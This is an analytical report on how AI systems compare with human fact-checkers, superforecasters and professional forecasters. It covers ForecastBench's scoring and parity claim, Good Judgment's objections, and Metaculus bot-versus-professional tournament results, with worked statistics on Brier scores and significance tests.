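A model can't be expected to agree with all professional fact-checkers if they disagree among themselves. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared how often fact-checkers agreed with each other and with AI models on 100 posts from X. Two human fact-checkers gave the same rating 64.0% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, and a bot from the AI search company Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time. Both rates were significantly lower than the rate between humans. Versions of Grok that software developers can use directly had agreement rates close enough to the human rate that the difference could be due to chance.

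Wack and Warren cite different figures for this study, apparently from a later version. On 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Two fact-checkers can agree on something false, and a model could match their rate of agreement while making worse mistakes. Many disagreements are also mild. The Grok and Perplexity bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and opposite ratings of "true" and "false" to only 13.6%. On the remaining third, their ratings differed by less.

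*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) added a way to settle such disputes. Specialists with fact-checking experience marked claims from AI answers as true or false, and senior experts decided the cases where the specialists disagreed. The specialists agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mostly about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly criticize the UN Security Council's legitimacy, and people can reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

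Finding the evidence may be a large part of the difficulty. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the passage each original judgement was based on, their labels and the original ones all agreed on 94% of a sample of 50 claims. Percentage agreement tends to be higher than alpha, and the claims were different, but the difference is still large.

An AI judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored a macro F1 of 0.69 against the settled labels in NewsBench. Wilde and colleagues don't report the individual specialists' scores against the same labels, which would have been the natural human baseline. Those scores would need to be interpreted with some care, because the specialists' own votes decided most of the labels.

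Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The 60% combines the AI's wins with cases that had no clear winner, so it isn't directly comparable to SAFE's 76% win rate. The specialists had been told to mark ambiguous claims as true, so in those cases they had followed the rule and the AI had broken it. The review also left out claims that the AI called true and the specialists called false, where the specialists may have done better.

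In a human audit, VeriScore, another automatic claim checker, also rejected too many claims. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels, using only the evidence supplied with each claim. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. An editor who uses such a tool should therefore have a person recheck the claims it rejects before cutting them.

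## ForecastBench: a 2024 superforecaster panel and the market price

A fact-checker can look for evidence that settles a claim, but a forecaster has to give a probability for something that hasn't happened yet. It is hard to call any single forecast wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, that is what should happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, usually with the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

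(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast as a number from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for giving their honest opinion. If the true chance of the event is p, a forecaster can expect a score of

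(f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f equals p. Nobody can avoid the second part, p(1 − p), because it comes from luck. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A low Brier score can therefore come from skill or from easy questions, which causes much of the trouble in comparing people with AI models.

### Who answered the questions in 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI models with superforecasters and the general public. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round with human forecasters, in July 2024. Every question is about the future, so no model can have memorized the answer.

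Software writes the "dataset questions" from regularly updated data, such as share prices, protest counts and weather records. One example is whether the average temperature at Abbeville, a French weather station, will be higher on a later date than on the forecast due date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The "market questions" come from four websites where people trade on future events or forecast them: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. Metaculus users put the chance at 48% in July 2024. The overall score averages the scores on the two question types.

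Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each earned $10 for a one-hour survey with 20 questions. The 39 superforecasters had nine days and earned $1,000 each, plus bonuses for accuracy. Each started by working alone on 20 questions. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, revise their own and answer more questions.

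Both human scores are aggregate baselines, calculated from the median forecast on each question. The public median came from an average of 49 people per question, and the superforecaster median from an average of eight.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
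| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, nearly tied with the public overall when it was given the market price. But it did better than the public on the dataset questions and worse on the market questions, so the near-tie depends on weighting the two types equally.

The gap between the superforecasters and the public reflects working conditions as well as skill. The superforecasters had nine days and could talk to each other, while the public had three minutes per question and no discussion.

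When a market question had no outcome yet, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast on whichever of the four websites the question came from. They argue that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. But until the outcome is known, a forecaster who agrees with the crowd looks accurate even if both are wrong.

### Better than the public, worse than superforecasters

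By October 2025, whether the models had succeeded depended on which human group they were compared with. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd on the ForecastBench leaderboard. Superforecasters still led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

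Bastani and colleagues conclude that leading AI systems now forecast better than non-expert humans. This probably understates the models' performance, because the median forecast of 49 people is usually more accurate than the forecast of a typical person in the group. The models had probably overtaken the typical member of the public earlier, but the published scores don't show when.

The superforecasters' lead kept shrinking. In March 2026 the institute also changed its scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

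(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50, so higher is now better. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best models 67.9. Linear extrapolation of the models' index scores gave May 2027 as the date they would match the superforecasters. The same method applied to their Brier scores had given March 2027, so the change of scale alone delayed the predicted date by two months.

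Unlike the Brier score, the new scale doesn't always reward honest forecasts, a flaw Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in an addendum. On a single question, someone who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 by answering 70%, but 70 by answering 100%. This incentive to exaggerate mostly disappears when the index summarizes many questions, as it does on the leaderboard.

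### The parity claim

The models caught up with superforecasters sooner than linear extrapolations had suggested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

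The p-value for the difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

None of these values is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that doesn't show that the forecasters are equally good, because a small sample can easily miss a real gap. Showing equality would require an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than an agreed margin. The case for equality is weakest for the Google DeepMind entry, because chance would produce a gap like that only about one time in seven.

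The institute acknowledged most of the important caveats. It had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, it relied on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and the results could change as more events happened. It also said the evidence better supported the AI systems matching superforecasters than beating them.

Others who cited the result were not always as cautious. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, still explained that parity meant "statistically indistinguishable". But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing ForecastBench and a live tournament. ForecastBench provides some support for the claim that they equal top human performance, but very little for the claim that they beat it.

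*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, includes one of the earlier claims of parity, based on a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' median was 0.111. The reviewers did not consider such results conclusive and asked for tests on events that had not happened yet, which ForecastBench's regular rounds provide.

### Good Judgment's reply

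Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also knows how superforecasters normally work. It objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a fixed baseline from July 2024, and it describes the people behind that baseline as individuals "working largely alone, with minimal updating".

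The superforecasters shared forecasts and reasons for about half of the nine days, so the complaint that they worked alone is only partly right. They were still a smaller and less structured group than a client would hire. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, even a basic order usually involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the study. Superforecasters working for clients also criticize one another's reasoning in a structured way and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

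On ForecastBench, neither superforecasters nor AI systems can revise their forecasts after the deadline, so the rule doesn't clearly favour the models. It probably disadvantages superforecasters more, though, if updating is one of their strengths. A company that wants an up-to-date probability every morning needs a test that lets both update their forecasts.

Good Judgment also argues that the questions suit machines. Even some market questions are easy to research in a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These examples illustrate the point well, but they don't show what share of the market questions are this easy to research. The company would prefer questions from governments and businesses about unfamiliar situations with little data.

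The dataset questions have also become easier to prepare for. In its April article, Good Judgment points out that developers now know the question templates and sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. The institute agrees that dataset questions may favour AI, because models are good at looking up data and working out how often something has happened before. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which counts only these questions. Such rankings can be short-lived. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but three had fallen below them by April.

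As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates.

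That one success is weak evidence of better judgement. With a forecast of 92%, the market would have scored 0.0064, and the superforecasters scored 0. If the Fed had not cut rates, the market would have scored 0.85 and the superforecasters 1. On average, going from 92% to 100% improves the score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%, and nobody can tell from one meeting whether it was. The Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, so even a full year of them is a small sample.

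### A group of people against one model

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the models. The commenter proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

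Combining forecasts gives an advantage. Suppose two people give an event chances of 60% and 90%, and it happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625, which is 0.0225 better. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.81, an average of 0.585, while the 75% forecast scores 0.5625, again 0.0225 better. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree. ForecastBench uses medians, which make the arithmetic less simple but usually help for the same reason.

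A gain of that size would matter here, since the superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by only 0.020 in October 2025. The published comparisons don't include a typical individual superforecaster's score, so it is unknown how much of this lead came from combining people's forecasts.

The complaint applies less to the systems behind the parity claim. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described how two leading entries worked in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI ran its model eight times on each question and averaged the forecasts. Cassi combined forecasts from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, then had another model review the reasoning. So by then both the human and the AI forecasts were aggregates, although eight runs of one model probably share more mistakes than eight people do.

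A comparison can also be unfair when researchers adjust only one side's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews another result, in which a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had applied Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities that tend to be too extreme or too cautious, to the model's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without this adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

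### When people and models answer different questions

The superforecasters answered questions from July 2024, and the latest models answered later ones. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets have no questions in common. Comparing the raw Brier scores would therefore partly measure which set was easier.

ForecastBench corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of each question. On dataset questions, a statistical model separates the effects of the forecaster and the question on each score. It can compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions if other forecasters answered questions from both sets. For example, if superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.04 on the 2026 questions, the new model is rated 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question.

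The calculation assumes that the old model is equally good in both years. It may not be, because its knowledge becomes outdated. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data is more than a year old. Comparing 2024 with 2026 may then require a chain of several models, and an error in any link carries over to the final comparison.

On market questions, ForecastBench uses the market price to compare forecasters from different years. It takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. This correction also assumes that beating the market by 0.02 was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If traders have improved, perhaps by using AI, the newer models face a harder test than the superforecasters did.

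A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the market scores in August 2026 using the institute's published data and code. By then, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had an outcome. Their median had a Brier score of 0.0830 on these questions and the market price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score was

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

These 57 questions were unusually hard for the market, whose average score on all the market questions used by August was only 0.0769. Someone who copied the market price on the due date for every question would therefore have a better unadjusted score than the superforecasters, even though the superforecasters beat the price on the questions they answered. This is a strong reason to adjust the scores in some way.

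On the market questions, Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220, 0.0047 ahead of the superforecasters. But the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. If the two estimates' errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.024 in either direction, so the results are compatible with a clear lead for either side.

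Dominus also checked whether the mix of questions had favored the superforecasters. Forecasters tend to do best against the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could make the superforecasters look better than they are. Correcting for this changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Why the superforecasters' published score fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. It fell because ForecastBench takes their difference from the market, adds the average difficulty of all market questions so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score, and then converts that result to the Brier Index.

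| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

For August, the last step is (1 − √0.0596) × 100 ≈ 75.6. Both parts of the calculation match the institute's account of its method. Bastani and colleagues state that the market's Brier score determines the difficulty of market questions, and Kučinskas and colleagues give the formula for the index. Dominus derived the April difficulty from the published index, but checked the August figure against the institute's data on individual questions.

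The average difficulty rose because the questions added later were harder for the market. This lowered everyone's index and hid much of the AI systems' progress. In April, Good Judgment led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. Converting 75.8 back with the April difficulty gives an adjusted score of about +0.0025, which is slightly worse than the market price. In August, Cassi's system had an index of only 76.6, but it was 0.0220 better than the market price. The best AI index rose by less than one point, while the best AI score improved by about 0.025 relative to the market.

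A reader who saw only the human figures might wrongly conclude that superforecasters had gotten worse, or that the institute had found errors in their forecasts. Comparing index scores from the same day avoids this mistake. Publishing the difference from the market, as Dominus recommends, would avoid it even when the dates differ.

### What a forecaster could score by copying

ForecastBench included a recent market price with each market question in the tournament. The superforecasters also had this price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A high score on these questions might therefore show only that a forecaster had copied an accurate price.

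Some models did little more than copy the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. This copying is largely why GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones.

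Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying every time. The displayed price was ten days old on the due date, and those ten days mattered. Over 3,175 questions, the old price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date had 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076. Adding this to the average difficulty gives

(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.9.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who simply copied the market price provided with each question. A forecaster who instead copied the latest price on the due date would have scored 72.3.

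In the institute's own tests of basic models, the median index across 30 runs was 51.5 when models didn't see the market price, hardly better than answering 50% every time. When they saw it, the median rose to 68.1, still below the score for copying the price. Many of these models are old or weak, so 51.5 is a poor guide to what the best systems could do without a price.

Good Judgment suspects that the leading AI systems may also be combining market prices instead of making their own forecasts, and complains that nobody has explored this. The institute had already published some evidence on the question. An early version of Cassi's system compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart, which improved its Brier score by almost 0.01, according to Bastani and colleagues. But copying can't explain all of the later system's result, since its index was 76.6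 and using the latest price as the forecast would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters also scored higher than the price, at 75.6.

It is less certain whether Cassi's system or the superforecasters can reliably beat the market. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. Only these two looked significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. With so many tests, about two such results would be expected by chance, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

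Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were an obvious group to test from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute chose because it ranked first, partly on the same questions. The top entry in a large field has usually had some luck, so the system's p-value probably exaggerates the evidence.

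*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a stricter baseline with no language model, which took the market price for market questions and past frequencies for dataset questions. On a sample of 200 market questions, the baseline had an index of 81.5, compared with 82.0 for a version of Cassi's system and 83.8 for the paper's own system, BLF. BLF was the only system that significantly beat the baseline overall, by 3.4 points, but its lead on market questions alone could have been due to chance.

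### The people behind a market price

The market price is a human baseline that costs researchers almost nothing, and new trades keep it from becoming outdated like the 2024 panel. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) contrasts Polymarket's worldwide pool of traders with the trained forecasters in other comparisons, and describes the traders as more representative of the setting in which people would use AI forecasts. But the traders are self-selected and don't represent the public, and those who bet more money have more influence on the price.

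Researchers also have to decide when to read the price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models that had no access to news after their training ended. Comparing them with the final market price would have been unfair, because traders kept learning until the event was decided, so the researchers also recorded the price on the date each model's training data ended. ForecastBench has the same problem on a smaller scale. The 0.0076 the market gained in ten days is more than 40% of the superforecasters' lead over it.

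The market price is the right baseline for someone who can look it up. A system that only matches it adds nothing for that person, even if it also matches superforecasters. But Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small range of questions of general interest, and that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A company wondering whether its supplier will go bankrupt needs to know how well a system forecasts without a market price. The scores behind the parity claim don't measure this, because the market questions included the market price.

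### The missing second panel

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published results by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, was still citing the July announcement on November 19. The superforecasts in the comparison therefore still date from July 2024. Professionals who competed live against bots on Metaculus in summer 2026 finished slightly ahead, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference.

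If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions in the new round, nobody will need to estimate how much harder one set of questions was than the other. The result could still depend on the size of the human group and on whether its members may use AI. Good Judgment expects that a round like the last one would only "reset the clock", and has proposed an open contest in which both sides keep updating their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers. This contest would measure the service Good Judgment sells more closely than the 2024 panel did. The organizers could also score each superforecaster's first forecast, made alone, on the same questions to find out how much teamwork and updating help.

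## Metaculus tournaments: professional forecasters competing live against bots

Since July 2024, a team of professional forecasters has competed against AI bots on the forecasting website Metaculus, with both answering the same new questions in the same season. The series, now called FutureEval, avoids the first problem that Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) raises about ForecastBench, where the superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions.

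### How a season works

A bot in this contest is a program that searches for news, prompts one or more language models for a forecast, and submits the result. Outsiders build most of them, and seven of the ten most successful bot makers in Spring 2026 were hobbyists.

That season ran from January to mid-April, and Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Ten professionals answered 100 of the bots' questions, chosen at random, and 99 of these counted. Metaculus picks its "Pro Forecasters" for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

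The professionals had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots had the last hour and a half of those three days. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus designed the contest to prevent the kind of copying that helped some models on ForecastBench.

The bots' short window to answer is less of a handicap than it seems. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. The bots also answer last, so they can use the most recent news.

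The outside bot makers competed for $50,000 in prizes, up from $30,000 in 2024. The report on the season doesn't give the professionals' pay, so it is hard to judge how much incentive they had to work on each question. They may also have had help from AI, since Metaculus (2026) acknowledges that its professionals use language models. The human baseline is therefore experts with current tools. That is the right comparison for a client choosing between professionals and bots, but it doesn't measure unaided human judgement.

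The method of entering a forecast can favour one side. Some bot makers noticed that questions with whole-number answers, such as Airbus's monthly deliveries, accepted decimals. Their bots put probability only on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making them better forecasters. This is much harder for people, who have to enter such forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converted the questions to a whole-number format when it discovered this.

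### The head-to-head score

Each side's forecasts are combined into a team forecast, which for a yes-or-no question is the median. The bots' score on the question is then

100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened, and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

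Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ +47. Because the professionals' forecast was more confident, they lose more relative to the bots if the event doesn't happen than they gain if it does.

An average score can be converted to a ratio of probabilities. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did (e^(−0.20) ≈ 0.82), for example 41% instead of 50%. A score of −1.25 means they typically gave it about 1% less.

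### Six seasons

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given | 0.935 (two-sided) |

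The professionals have led in all six seasons, three times by a statistically significant margin. The first four results show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the true gap might have been about −15 throughout. The bots then improved sharply. The intervals for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. Metaculus reports no match against professionals for the seasons in between, so it is unclear whether the bots improved gradually or all at once.

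Better models are the obvious cause, but the contest also changed. The first season had only yes-or-no questions, and later seasons added numerical and multiple-choice ones. Metaculus reported that the bot "team" in Q4 2024 was a single bot. The field grew from 55 bots in the first season (Liptay, 2024, *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*) to 274 in Summer 2026. The ten best of 274 will usually be stronger than the ten best of 55, even if the typical bot is no better.

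The p-values for 2026 look further apart than they are because they come from different kinds of test. A one-sided test checks only whether the professionals were better, while a two-sided test checks for a lead either way. The two-sided value for Spring would be about 0.49. The change in score from Spring to Summer was well within chance (p = 0.784), so it does not show that the bots closed most of the remaining gap over the summer.

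The summer's p-value of 0.935 is easy to misread as a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. It means only that two equal teams would show a gap of at least 0.26 points that often by luck. As on ForecastBench, failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality, and here the score and the p-value together show how noisy the test was. A score of −0.26 with this p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, and therefore a 95% interval of roughly

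−0.26 ± 6.3, or −6.6 to 6.0.

The result is compatible with a modest lead of about the same size for either the professionals or the bots, but it rules out a gap like those of 2025.

The Spring result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, but the Summer result would narrowly fail. Although the Spring score is further from zero, it is better evidence of near-equality because scores varied less from question to question.

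Live contests take a long time to detect small differences between professionals and bots. The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The professionals answer about 100 questions in a season, so narrowing the Spring interval from ±3.6 points to ±1 would take about 3.6² ≈ 13 times as many, or nearly 1,300.

Counting wins makes the Spring result look more decisive. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, a split that coin tosses would produce only about once in a hundred tries. But counting wins rewards overconfidence. If one forecaster gives ten similar events a 95% chance, another gives them 90%, and nine happen, the first wins nine questions to one. The second, whose probability matched the outcomes, leads by an average of 2 points per question on the head-to-head score. Metaculus found a similar pattern, with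 many of the bots' wins larger than the professionals'.

### Ten bots, one bot or all of them

The Summer 2026 result depends on how the forecasters are grouped. The ten professionals and the ten best bots nearly tied. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals led clearly, taking the first four places and six of the first ten. A team of all 274 bots lost heavily, scoring −12.08 against the professionals, about as badly as the bot team of 2024.

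The large team did worse because a median moves toward the typical member, and the typical bot is much weaker than the best ones. In the Spring results, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams got steadily worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 members. The score of −12.08 is a fair measure of what someone would get by averaging every available bot, but a poor measure of AI against people, because the human side included only experts. The natural comparison for 274 unselected bots is a few hundred ordinary Metaculus users.

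The individual ranking is biased in the other direction because it compares people who worked as a group with bots that worked alone. Each professional had read nine colleagues' forecasts and may have changed their own in response, while the bots had not seen each other's forecasts. This also helps to explain why the professionals dominated individually but barely won as a team, because the bots got most of the benefits of pooling only when their forecasts were combined.

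The ranking also depends on whether it uses total or average scores. In Spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, but Metaculus ranks by total score, so a bot gains nothing on a question it misses. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average score per question was 23.16, higher than those of six of the ten professionals. That average is very uncertain (11 to 35), and the bot may have been lucky in the questions it answered. The total is more useful to a client who needs an answer every time, but the average is a better measure of the forecasts the bot did make.

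### How the ten bots are chosen

Metaculus chooses the ten bots for its team by ranking them on questions that the professionals don't answer (198 of them counted in Spring). Choosing the bots with the best scores against the professionals would partly mean choosing the luckiest, and good luck on one set of questions mostly doesn't carry over to another. It can carry over when two questions depend on the same event, so Metaculus gives some related questions less weight. Removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top.

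This is a sound procedure, and the professionals also had to qualify through their results in earlier seasons. It still favours the bots somewhat, because they qualify on the current season's results. A bot that breaks down in February drops out of the team, but a professional who has a bad spring stays in. A client who wanted forecasts in January could not have known which ten bots would be best by April.

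Choosing them by the previous season's ranking would test what such a client could buy. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for 2026, and the bots' results in another Metaculus contest suggest it might matter.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and the current one has $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Bots may enter but can't win money (Metaculus, 2026). In Spring 2026, Preseen's bot came third, behind two people. On August 20, with the Summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

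Alexander cited the Cup, a live tournament, along with ForecastBench when claiming that AI had caught up with top forecasters. The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches with the professionals, mainly because its participants chose to enter and can do as much or as little as they like. Metaculus's results for a simple bot, which gave one model a standard prompt and a news search, show how much this matters.

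| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who forecast on more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In Spring 2026, this bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who answered most of the questions. Its rank is 33rd in both columns because all 32 entrants above it were in that smaller group. The other thousand or so entrants, many of whom may have forecast on a handful of questions and never returned, mainly raised the bot's percentile.

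Updating gives bots a further advantage over casual entrants. FutureEval scores one forecast per question, when the question closes, while Metaculus's ordinary peer score averages over the whole time a question is open. Under that kind of scoring, a bot that checks the news every morning will gain on a person who made an equally good forecast three weeks ago and hasn't updated it since. Frequent updating is useful to clients, but it shouldn't be mistaken for better judgement about the same evidence.

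A Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. Only two of the people in the top ten in spring were there midway through the summer. Two bots also repeated their success, but Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. De Neufville, whose own company had done well, compares the Cups to exhibition matches, which seems fair, and doesn't think they establish that bots are as good as human forecasters.

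### What short-term questions leave out

When forecasters and bots compete live on the same questions, their scores can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty. The human baseline is also current, which matters if people are improving too, perhaps with AI's help.

Even recent tournament results can be out of date by the time people quote them. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led every season "by a large margin". That statement came from a review of the first four seasons, the last of which had ended a year earlier. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reported the Spring result in September.

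Good Judgment also objects that the questions are short-term, which is harder to fix. Metaculus needs answers within the season, so the Spring questions all concerned events up to May 2026. For many of them, a forecaster can do well by finding the latest figure and checking how much it usually changes in a month. That method won't help much with questions about 2035, and a contest on those would have to wait nine years for its results, by which time its bots would be obsolete.

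Conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a certain tax passes, are also missing, because they can't be scored if the condition isn't met. Decision-makers often want such forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts there thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. A tie on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence of how bots and professional forecasters would compare as policy advisers.

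The head-to-head score also doesn't reveal errors that both sides make. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, and AI then did so. If both teams say 5% and the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.05/0.05) = 0, the same as if both had said 95%, even though either 5% forecast would have badly misled a user who relied on it. Catching such errors requires scoring each side against the outcomes too.

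Some forecasting errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. In the first season, Metaculus checked whether the probabilities forecast for two narrower outcomes added up to the probability forecast for the broader outcome that comprised them. The professionals' median forecasts for the narrower outcomes summed to 1.02 times their forecast for the broader one. The bots' summed to 1.24 times theirs, which cannot be right whatever happens. This check needs no human baseline, and Metaculus could run it on the current bots before any of the questions resolve.

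## What the cases share and how to design a comparison

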